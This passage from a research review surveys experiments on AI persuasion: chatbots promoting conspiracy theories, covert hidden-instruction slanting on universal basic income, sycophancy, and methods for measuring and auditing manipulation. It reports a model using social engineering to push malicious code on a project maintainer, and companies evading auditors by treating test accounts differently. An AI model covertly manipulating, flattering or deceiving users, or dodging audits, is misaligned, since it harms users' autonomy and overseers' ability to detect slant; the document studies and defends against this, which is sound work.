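On average, arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for the conspiracy. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference to GPT-4o, which argued for the conspiracy in 97% of conversations. The more recent models changed beliefs more than GPT-4o had, but they talked to different people, so this only suggests that persuasive power is growing. Making more false claims didn't reliably make a model more persuasive. Gemini made the most false claims of the three newer models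 in the table and raised belief the least.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and barely affected debunking. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context, like the assistant that mentioned only the findings in favour of a new road. Some definitions would count this as manipulation.

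GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies or argued against them. Belief in the conspiracies fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A capable model can therefore have strong safeguards against promoting conspiracies, but three of the four newer models in the study did not.

People were poor judges of accuracy. In the 2026 contest with experts, whether listeners felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. In the conspiracy study, people who talked to the unsafeguarded GPT-4o rated it about equally unbiased whichever side it took.

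The truth had other advantages. Debunking caused very large changes more often, moving 16% of people at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the same model promoted the theory. It also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post online. When a second chatbot corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level. That correction came immediately and covered every false claim, which few people misled outside a study can expect.

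People who trusted AI more shifted their views further in either direction, while frequent users shifted less. If that pattern holds over time, experience with chatbots may offer some protection, though frequent use may also increase trust.

### How long the effects last

A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In a longer follow-up to the 2026 experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policy positions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

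Opinions apparently move back quickly at first and then more slowly. If a 12.9-point effect lost 60% of its remaining size every month, only about 0.1 points would be left after five months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

The effects of debunking seem to last longer. In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, the reduction in conspiracy belief was much the same two months later. One possible reason is that learning a specific fact, such as why the flag on the Moon appears to wave, permanently removes a reason for the belief. The experiments that promoted conspiracies can't show whether their effects would have lasted, because the researchers corrected the false claims straight away.

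A popular assistant could persuade someone again long before the effect of the last conversation faded. If someone had one such conversation a month, each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points, and the effects simply added up, the total after a year would be about 23 points. But people may get used to the arguments or stop listening. Kalla's eight-week trial of covert persuasion found almost no change in people's political views, which is a reason to doubt that the effects simply add up.

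### Beyond paid volunteers

Participants in all these experiments were paid, so the results don't show whether people would give a chatbot that much attention unpaid. In the contest with experts, strangers typed to each other, and friends, doctors or experienced politicians might do better than debaters, particularly in person. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared answers, as a campaign worker could.

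Tadepalli points out that study results have changed over time. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven earlier studies found AI about as persuasive as people on average, while the newest studies found it more persuasive. Better models are probably part of the reason, but researchers have also switched from single messages to conversations and learned which instructions make models more persuasive.

The newest models in the 2026 contest were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and companies have released stronger ones since. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Persuasion experiments need thousands of human participants, so they will probably keep lagging behind new releases.

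The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that supported both Hackenburg studies, has tested AI's influence on more than 80,000 people. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) also describes an attempt to influence someone who wasn't a paid volunteer. In the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The incident is evidence that a model may use such tactics when they serve its task, but one case can't show how often they would work.

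## Whether people notice being influenced

Most of the chatbots in those experiments argued openly for one side, so people could usually tell that they were facing an attempt at persuasion. The worry about more capable systems is mainly about influence that people miss, and they can miss three separate things:

- the attempt: something is trying to influence them
- the direction: which way it pushes
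- the change: it has altered what they believe or want

Someone may know that a shopping assistant earns commission but not know which brands pay it. They may know the brands and still not notice that they like one of them more than they did a month ago.

When influence is crude, people can tell that something is trying to sway them and in which direction. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on X, began making claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users could hardly miss it, and by 17 May it was the subject of a New York Times column. The outcry doesn't show whether Grok changed anyone's mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla open their November 2026 paper with this episode, and their eight-week field experiment tests the effect of a much subtler version.

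### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. People first used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. Those who already had a favourite chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group, with 1,422 people, got a chatbot with a hidden instruction. The other two kept the ordinary version, and one of them, with 632 people, also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

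The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against whatever the person already thought about UBI. When a conversation touched on topics like jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was supposed to mention UBI in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted.

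Such openings turned out to be rare. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned at all, so the researchers gave everyone on the platform an economics story in their daily digest and a set of suggested questions about money. By the end about 60% had seen a mention, and 44% had received an argument for the side the researchers had assigned. (The chatbot often hedged when it was supposed to argue against UBI.)

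The covert group's attitudes moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved people 0.36. The researchers estimate that on a ballot proposal for $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert influence would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Part of the reason is that the covert group saw very little persuasive text. On average, a person in that group had 1.2 conversations that argued the assigned side, and a typical conversation that raised UBI included about 54 words on it. That is roughly 65 words in eight weeks, compared with about 212 in the open chat. But if persuasion were proportional to word count, 65 words would have moved people by 0.11 SD, about three times the measured effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for UBI received more than twice as many arguments as people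 with few, but were no more persuaded.

The effects of the arguments also didn't appear to accumulate. Seven weekly surveys found no detectable effect and no upward trend. The effect was larger, at 0.099 SD, among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one within a week. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, but the pattern is what we would expect if the effect of a passing remark mostly fades within days.

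### What the users noticed

At the end, people rated several statements about the chatbot on a five-point scale. Compared with people who had used the unmodified version, the covert group agreed slightly more that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.120 SD). The first difference is 0.131 points on the scale, as if 13 in every 100 people had answered one step higher. Both differences were only just statistically significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions.

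These ratings measure whether people noticed the attempt to influence them. They don't show whether anyone knew that the issue was UBI, which side the chatbot was on, or if their own view had changed.

A difference of 13 people in 100 may sound like a nearly perfect disguise. Relative to how little it achieved, though, the covert chatbot was about as conspicuous as the open one:

| | Change in attitude | Rise in "trying to persuade me" |
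|---|---|---|
| Eight covert weeks | 0.034 SD | 0.128 SD |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 1.55 SD |

In both rows the rating rose about four times as much as the attitude did. The comparison is rough because the true covert effect could be anywhere from zero to 0.069 SD, but it doesn't support the idea that a covert approach can persuade people without making them suspicious. The open conversation also shows that people can recognise an attempt to influence them and still change their attitudes.

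The covert group said they were less willing to recommend the chatbot and to keep using it, both by 0.113 SD. They didn't detectably use it less during the trial, but the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week, so this is weak evidence about whether customers would leave.

A side analysis used a reward model, the kind of model used to train chatbots for approval, to compare covert and open persuasion. The researchers took 437 messages to which the covert chatbot had replied with a mention of UBI, and generated a second reply to each under the instruction to persuade openly. The reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher on average, but scored the two about the same when the second reply didn't mention UBI. Training on ratings would therefore probably discourage a chatbot from lecturing people, but it might do nothing to discourage slanted asides. These scores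 are only one reward model's predictions, and users' own ratings could differ.

### How far the result reaches

Several features of the trial should have made covert persuasion easier. Few people have firm views on UBI, and it comes up more naturally than most political subjects. On this platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, compared with 0.04% for abortion. The payments and the suggested questions created more chances to bring it up. The researchers expect an even smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

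Other features of the study point the opposite way. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, which they deliberately kept mild, and didn't train it to persuade. They tested one topic. Participants had known the chatbot for a month, whereas someone may rely on an assistant for years. They also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which probably made them more suspicious than ordinary users and may have made them harder to persuade.

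I think the most important limit is a different one.

The hidden instruction made the chatbot bring up a subject the person hadn't asked about. This is hard to do often and fairly easy to spot. A chatbot can instead slant its answer to the person's own question.

The same researchers tried this in a July pilot on the same platform. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to give a balanced account or to stress the benefits for mental health and not volunteer any harms. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the eight weeks on UBI. About 0.10 SD remained three weeks later, and nine weeks after the pilot the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers asked about bias and persuasion only in the September survey, so nobody knows how many people in the pilot noticed.

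### Slants that mostly passed unnoticed

Three other lines of research also built the slant into a task people were already doing, and most participants gave no sign of noticing it.

The oldest study is about search engines. In 2015 Robert Epstein (not the Epstein who studied values on X) and Ronald Robertson published *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, which reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Everyone could read the same real web pages about two candidates, and only the order of the search results differed. Rankings that favoured one candidate shifted voting preferences by 20% or more. In *America's Digital Shield*, his 2023 testimony to the US Senate, Epstein said that 99.5% of participants in the Indian experiment, held during the 2014 election, showed no awareness of the bias.

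Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with a British election and mostly American participants. The number who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 39%, so if 50 people in 100 had chosen that candidate beforehand, about 70 would do so afterwards. This is a very large effect, but the participants knew little about one of the candidates and had no stake in the result.

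In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 Americans were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested sentences favouring one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

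Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical choices about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They discussed the options with a neutral chatbot, a chatbot with a hidden aim, or one that also had a list of psychological tactics. In the personal conflicts, people shifted towards a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative chatbot and 13% with the neutral one. For purchases the figure was about 60% with the manipulative chatbots. (The paper gives both 28% and 36% for the neutral one.)

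The researchers measured noticing in quite different ways:

| Study | What people answered | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, search | Whether anything about the results had bothered them, and what | The attempt | 8.1% mentioned bias |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Whether the suggestions were balanced and reasonable | The attempt | 10% said no if the slant matched their own view, 30% if it didn't |
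| Jakesch and colleagues | Whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | The change | 34% said yes if the slant matched their view, about 20% if it didn't |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | General feedback, with no question about motives | The attempt | 13% suspected the chatbot with a hidden aim, 29% the one with tactics, none the neutral one |
| Sabour and colleagues, conflicts | The same | The attempt | 8%, 10% and 2.5% |

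None of these questions is about the direction of the push, although some people who complained of bias presumably knew which side it favoured.

The low figures for search and for Sabour and colleagues' chatbots are minimums, because people were counted only if they raised the matter themselves. In another version of the search experiments, a banner told people that their results favoured a named candidate, yet only 21.5% mentioned bias. Some of the others must have read the banner and not been bothered. So we can't conclude that the 92% who didn't mention bias when there was no banner were all unaware of it.

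Jakesch and colleagues asked people directly, which avoids this problem but creates another. People were three times as likely to call the suggestions unbalanced when they disagreed with them, so they may have been detecting disagreement more than bias. Either way, people are least likely to notice a slant that matches what they already think, and training systems on approval rewards that kind of slant.

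It is harder to tell whether people notice when they have changed. About three in four people with an assistant accepted at least some of its text, but no more than about a third thought it had affected their argument, which suggests that many were wrong about their writing. But the share who approved of social media rose by only ten percentage points, so many of those who said the assistant hadn't influenced their views could have been right. Researchers would need to know how far each person's opinion had moved to tell who was mistaken.

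*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later paper by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, came closer to this with two experiments covering 2,582 people. According to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), the second experiment recorded people's opinions on issues such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before they wrote about them. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side but did not change in the control group, and most people called the suggestions balanced and denied being influenced by them. In the first experiment, opinions moved even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words, and who would have had especially good reason to think the assistant hadn't influenced them.

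Sabour and colleagues' results also suggest that showy tactics don't serve a manipulator well. With purchases, the list of psychological tactics roughly doubled the share of people who voiced suspicion but didn't increase the share who chose badly. Each group had only about 39 people, so the doubling means roughly eleven people voiced suspicion instead of five. Still, the result fits what happened with Grok, and it means the manipulation people report may not be representative of the manipulation that works.

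### Whether warnings and labels help

People who notice an influence don't necessarily resist it. Among participants who saw no banner in the 2017 search experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose by 68% in the few who mentioned bias and by 37% in the rest. Nobody knows why. Epstein has suggested that people trust a computer's ranking to be objective, but reading more of the one-sided pages might also have made people both easier to persuade and more likely to notice the slant. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't assign people to notice the bias.

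Warnings have a mixed record:

| Warning | Effect on the influence |
|---|---|
| Search: a banner naming the favoured candidate | Rise in support fell from 39% to 22% |
| Search: the banner plus a label on every result | Fell to 14% |
| Writing assistant: a warning about bias before or after writing | No reduction |

People who saw the labels in the search experiment spent more time on lower-ranked results, where the other candidate's pages were, and this seems to be how the labels reduced the effect. Only a ranking that alternated between the candidates removed it completely. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Williams-Ceci's colleague Mor Naaman said they had warned people before and after they used the writing assistants and "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci wondered whether people need the warning when the biased suggestion appears.

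An October 2026 trial by Smith, Eslami and colleagues, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, offers some support for that idea. In it, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface called DISARM, which marked manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies, explained them and named the aim they might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's aim. They also rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less reliable and less well-intentioned, so they had noticed the attempt to manipulate them.

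The researchers had first tested a prototype on 12 people. Short tags under the suspicious messages worked best, and one participant said the tags gave a name to a feeling of being pushed. Hardly anyone used a side panel that listed every tactic used so far, because it was too much to read. The prototype's chatbot was so blatant that people noticed the manipulation without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main trial.

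A 78% reduction is large, but everyone in the trial was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so a label was nearly always warranted. In ordinary use, most conversations would presumably be honest. Suppose 10 conversations in 1,000 are manipulative, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 59 conversations, and about 50 of them would be false alarms. People might learn to ignore the labels or start to distrust good advice.

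A company that slants its chatbot on purpose won't label the slant, so someone else would have to. Epstein and colleagues proposed a browser extension to do this for search. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that independent auditors could put the same questions to a chatbot repeatedly and watch for changes, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the text. But the auditors would need accounts with different histories. The chatbot in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's experiment argued for universal basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it, so an auditor using a single account would have seen only one side.

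Even with a perfect label, people can't tell how much an assistant has changed their views. Suppose someone's support for a policy is 56 out of 100 and would have been 50 without the assistant. They know from the label to adjust downwards, but if they guess that the assistant moved them by 2 points they will settle on 54, and if they guess 10 they will overshoot to 46.

### Flattery

Chatbot users seem to discuss flattery more readily than other forms of influence. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from the second half of 2025. Many users recognised flattery from stock phrases, such as praise for the question at the start of a reply. Others tested for it by proposing a business idea they knew to be bad, asking the same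 thing with the opposite framing, pretending to be somebody else, or comparing the answer with another chatbot's.

These methods are sensible, and they can show both that a chatbot is trying to influence someone and in which direction, since a chatbot that praises two contradictory plans is plainly agreeing with whoever is asking. But people who haven't noticed flattery don't post about it, so the forum can't show how often people notice it. By the researchers' rough count, only about 0.26% of users expressed concern that flattery was giving people an inflated view of themselves.

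A small study suggests that people often don't notice milder flattery. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. They readily objected to false claims of authority, commercial agendas and prying questions, but often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot manners. This happened even though they had a neutral reply for comparison, which users don't normally have.

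Some people notice the flattery and want it anyway. In both studies a minority liked the agreeable replies, and on Reddit these were often people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. They would learn little from a label, but they may not be the best judges of whether the flattery is good for them.

### Arguing back

Most of the traps Reddit users set are ways of arguing with the chatbot. Participants in Tomaino's studies, however, argued back less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to an AI, at least on everyday topics.

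This complicates the usual advice to disclose that a chatbot is a chatbot. Disclosure prevents one kind of deception, but people can't learn from it whether the chatbot is trying to influence them, in which direction, or whether their views have changed. It may also make them less inclined to raise the objections that would expose a slant. The link between arguing less and missing a slant is a guess, because Tomaino's studies measured only arguing and persuasion. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving people a slanted chatbot, telling half of them that it is a person, and asking everyone afterwards which side it was on.

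## How the effects can be measured

To estimate how much a system has changed someone's thinking, researchers need a baseline for what that person would have thought without it. They take this baseline from other people, an earlier survey, or a simulation, and their choice can change the size of the estimated effect and sometimes its direction.

### Choosing a baseline

In the rent-control example, the reader's support rose from 50 to 56 during a year with one feed. The four baselines below use invented numbers for what that support would otherwise have been.

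| Baseline | Support for rent control | Apparent effect of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| The reader a year earlier | 50 | +6 |
| No feed at all | 57 | −1 |
| A random feed | 53 | +3 |
| A feed in date order | 51 | +5 |

A reader's own earlier views are the easiest baseline to collect, because they require only one earlier survey. But this comparison attributes every change in the reader's views over the year to the feed, including changes caused by something else, such as a rent increase. In their 2023 paper on defining manipulation, Carroll and colleagues add that many changes are good for people. A news feed that kept someone well informed would score badly on this measure because it would change their views.

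Studying people who give up a feed, which sounds closest to the original question, compares the feed with whatever they replace it with, which might be talk radio. These people also still hear about what was on the feed from friends who use it.

A random feed removes the ranker's choices but keeps any slant in the catalogue. If 70% of the available articles oppose rent control, about 70% of the articles in a random feed will too. Few people would put up with such a feed for a year, so researchers mostly have to simulate it.

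A date-ordered feed is easier to test because some platforms already offer one. But it favours whoever posts most often. It also includes posts from accounts that people found through the algorithm, which is probably why Gauthier and colleagues detected a political effect when they turned X's algorithm on but not when they turned it off.

The measured effect can also depend on the month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates switching users to a chronological feed that shows only accounts they have retweeted before. The switch reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but it raised engagement in about a third of the months.

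The best baseline depends on the decision the measurement will inform. A regulator who might require platforms to offer posts in date order should compare the feed with date order, and someone thinking of deleting the app should compare it with life without the app. If there is no particular decision to inform, it seems wise to report results against more than one baseline.

### Predicting a recommender's effects before release

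Ideally a company would find out how a recommender changes people before releasing it. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues that Russell cited to the Senate proposes a way to do this with existing logs.

As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, a person's liking for an item is the inner product *u·x*, where *u* lists the person's preferences and *x* the item's attributes. At each step the recommender shows several items and the person picks one. The log records the items shown and the picks, but not the preferences.

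To get from picks to preferences, the researchers have to assume a rule for how people choose:

chance of picking an item ∝ how common it is in the selection × e^(β × liking)

β describes how consistently someone picks what they like best. If two equally common items have likings of 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time.

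The rest of the method has four steps:

1. Train a transformer on the logs. It reads a person's history and estimates their current preferences, and the choice rule turns that estimate into a forecast of the next pick. Training improves the forecasts, so the network learns how preferences change without anyone telling it what they are.
2. Let the new recommender offer a selection to a simulated person, draw a pick from the forecast, add the pick to the history, and repeat. Many such runs show where the recommender would probably take people's preferences.
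3. Do the same with a recommender that chooses at random. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of preferences are.

The ideal baseline for step 3 would be a person who could see the whole catalogue and choose freely how their own tastes develop. No such person exists, so step 3 uses the random recommender instead.

For step 4, let *x*ₜ be the item picked at step *t* under the new recommender, *u*ₜ the preferences the person has developed by then, and *n*ₜ their natural preferences at the same step. The distance is

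D = sum over all steps of the average of (*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*n*ₜ)

What people choose under the new recommender is rated twice, once by their current tastes and once by their natural tastes, meaning those they would otherwise have had. D is the sum of the differences. Suppose a viewer watches quiz shows on three evenings and rates them 5, 6 and 8. With natural tastes, the viewer would have rated them 5, 5 and 4, so D is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5.

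D isn't quite a distance in the ordinary sense. If the viewer has also lost a love of opera, but the service never shows opera, D doesn't change. D can also be negative, when people would have liked their picks more with their natural tastes.

### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could check the estimates against true preferences only in simulation. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users drifted towards tastes they expected to be easy to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory. Users chose more consistently in two regions of the circle, where β, the measure of consistency, reached 1 (near 80°) and 4 (near 270°), so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten picks each.

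This table gives the total liking for the items users picked, rated in two ways. D is the first rating minus the second. These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Rated by developed tastes | Rated by natural tastes | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

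The ordinary long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by giving people things that, given their natural tastes, they would on balance have disliked.

With the penalty, the recommender is still rewarded in training for how much people like an item now, but equally for how much they would have liked it with their original tastes and with their natural ones. An item that appeals only to reshaped tastes therefore brings little reward. The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's D by more than 90%. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though few companies would agree.

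A real company couldn't train on people's true preferences, so the researchers repeated the work using only the network's estimates. A penalised recommender trained entirely on the network's simulated people did almost as well as one trained on the "real" ones. But the network's estimate of D for the ordinary long-horizon recommender was about 3.5 instead of 8.6.

The method still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, so it looks more useful for comparing two designs than for checking one against a fixed limit. The underestimate probably arose because the logs contained few histories like those a manipulative recommender produces. More varied logs might help, and platforms with many past versions of their ranker probably have them.

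Real people will also be harder to model because their tastes depend on what they believe about the world as well as what they expect the feed to show them. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The choice rule could be wrong too, although the estimates remained fairly accurate when the researchers deliberately used a slightly wrong one.

### Google DeepMind's test with real people

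Chatbot developers can test a model on volunteers before release, so they don't have to simulate anyone's preferences. Akbulut and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, personal finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

People gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as which of two invented supplements they preferred. Some then read cards that favoured one side. Others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the model had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. In the other, its instructions also told it to use manipulative techniques. Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or investing a bonus.

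The researchers scored propensity and efficacy separately. For propensity, another language model checked each reply for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. For efficacy, they compared people who had talked to the model with people who had read the cards. The table shows how many of those who started on the other side switched.

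| Subject | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In finance, 327 people changed sides and 175 didn't after talking to the manipulative model, which gives odds of 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 153 to 282, or 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 / 0.54, or about 3.4, but the share who changed sides was 65% with the model and 35% with the cards, which is less than double.

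The effects on action were smaller. The share who invested their bonus rose from 52% with the cards to 62% with the manipulative model, and the share willing to sign a petition rose from 34% to 40%. In health, neither version of the model detectably changed what people did.

The model's weak results in health may partly reflect a stronger baseline. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, persuaded people better than the finance cards, which looked like analysts' opinions. Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that a model tested on Americans will have the same effects in other countries.

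### Why more manipulative cues didn't mean more success

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of the manipulative model's replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% for the model with only a goal. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes, which covered opinions, petitions and donations.

One explanation is that some cues backfire. In the paper's corrected results, people changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the model disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These effects could easily cancel out in a count that adds all the cues together, so the count would not predict how much people changed.

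Alternatively, most of the persuasion may have come from something both versions did, such as supplying relevant facts. The Hackenburg experiments suggest that this is what persuades people.

The causation could also run the other way. If the model appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, those appeals would correlate with failure without causing it. Researchers would have to assign individual cues at random to find out, which this study didn't do.

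The cue counts are unreliable. The judging model was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set. Experts' labels agreed with the model's slightly more often than chance would predict, and did not agree with ordinary people's labels. Such errors would make any real link between cues and outcomes look weaker than it is.

Simulated users cost less than volunteers and can't be harmed. They may be good for finding manipulative behaviour, but apparently not for estimating how often real people would encounter it. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the volunteers with simulated users, the cue rates more than doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%.

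These methods all measure the effects of one short conversation with a model that was given a goal. A model trained for engagement might have no instruction to persuade anyone, and its effects might take months to appear.

### Holdout groups

Measuring slow effects requires following people after a new algorithm is released. A platform can do this with a holdout group, a random sample of users who keep the old version or get a feed without personalisation while everyone else gets the new algorithm. New users are especially valuable because those held out from their first day provide a baseline that the algorithm has never influenced.

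To measure beliefs as well as engagement, a platform would mostly need to add surveys. Stray and colleagues did something similar from outside the platforms, combining records of what people did on them with several rounds of surveys.

Holdouts underestimate effects that spread between people. Suppose a feed makes its users 3 points more hostile to the other party, and their angrier posts make the people in the holdout 1 point more hostile. The comparison will show an effect of 2 points instead of 3. Holding out whole towns or friendship groups would help, though the groups would never be completely separate.

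Participants also drop out of experiments, or don't keep to the feed they were assigned. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, about 85% of participants said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed, and those who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who didn't (22.7% versus 20.9%). The researchers checked that this didn't explain their results. The gap could grow over several years, and if the people a feed annoys most drop out, the results from those who remain will make the feed look better than it is.

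### Audits with test accounts and repeated prompts

Outsiders who can't run a holdout can create test accounts. An auditor might set up two that differ only in whether they follow left-wing or right-wing politicians, let software scroll through both feeds, and compare what appears. Li and Gao mention audits that traced paths through YouTube's recommendations to radical channels, and a separate study of what real users watched there. Both kinds of study are needed because an audit can find a path that hardly anyone takes.

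A test account also has no opinions to change. It can show that a feed is slanted, but not that the slant affects anyone.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla suggest an equivalent for chatbots, which is to question them repeatedly. Chatbots vary their wording at random, so one odd answer means little. The results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Before the eight-week experiment, the three researchers tested their hidden instruction on 100 opening messages from real conversations. With the version favouring universal basic income (UBI), the chatbot brought up UBI in response to 30% of them. In live use, the covert chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations.

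An auditor who asked ten questions like the 100 test messages would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention of UBI. In everyday conversations, the auditor would need about 100 tries for the same chance. The auditor would then have to realise that UBI was the subject to look for, and show that the chatbot had mentioned it less often before.

Auditors should also weight their findings by how often people ask such questions. According to Anthropic's figures, which the same paper cites, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. If a chatbot slanted 30% of its answers on that subject, about 0.15% of all conversations, or one in 670, would contain a slanted answer. Those answers might still reach many undecided voters in the last week of a campaign.

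A company that wanted to avoid detection could treat accounts differently if they looked automated. It would have more trouble deceiving researchers who study copies of conversations donated by volunteers, though the volunteers probably wouldn't be typical users.

### Data access under EU law

Much of this work depends on the data platforms share, and they have been sharing less. X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

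By contrast, Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks" such as harm to elections. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk that the law now covers about 25 services. ChatGPT, a recent addition, counts as a search engine because the law has no category for AI platforms.

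Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request data on how platforms' systems work, including their recommendation algorithms, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough.

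Progress has been slow. By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission has more firmly enforced the separate duty to share public data, and has fined X.

Even complete logs would show what people saw and clicked but not what they believed, so researchers would have to match the logs with surveys of users who agreed to take part. A right to see data also doesn't allow researchers to run their own experiments by changing users' feeds. The most valuable data to request are therefore probably the records of a platform's own A/B tests, in which the platform has already assigned users at random.

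### How large a test has to be

The eight-week chatbot experiment shows how hard small effects are to measure. The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 SD on average across everyone assigned to it, including people it never reached with an argument. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment raised the share who met at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only the people it reached, the effect on them was

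0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The researchers' own estimate, which adjusts for other differences between people, is 0.068.

This calculation assumes that being in the covert group changed people's attitudes only through those arguments. If half-hearted mentions that didn't count as arguments also had an effect, the true effect per person reached is lower. Dividing also magnifies the uncertainty, and the effect on those reached could be anywhere from zero to 0.136 SD.

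Dividing the average effect by the rise in exposure keeps the benefit of random assignment. Comparing the control group with only the people who encountered an argument could bias the result, because people who chat about money and jobs may differ from everyone else to begin with.

To plan a new experiment, researchers choose the smallest effect they want to detect and the chance of detecting it, known as the power. With 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each of two equal groups needs about

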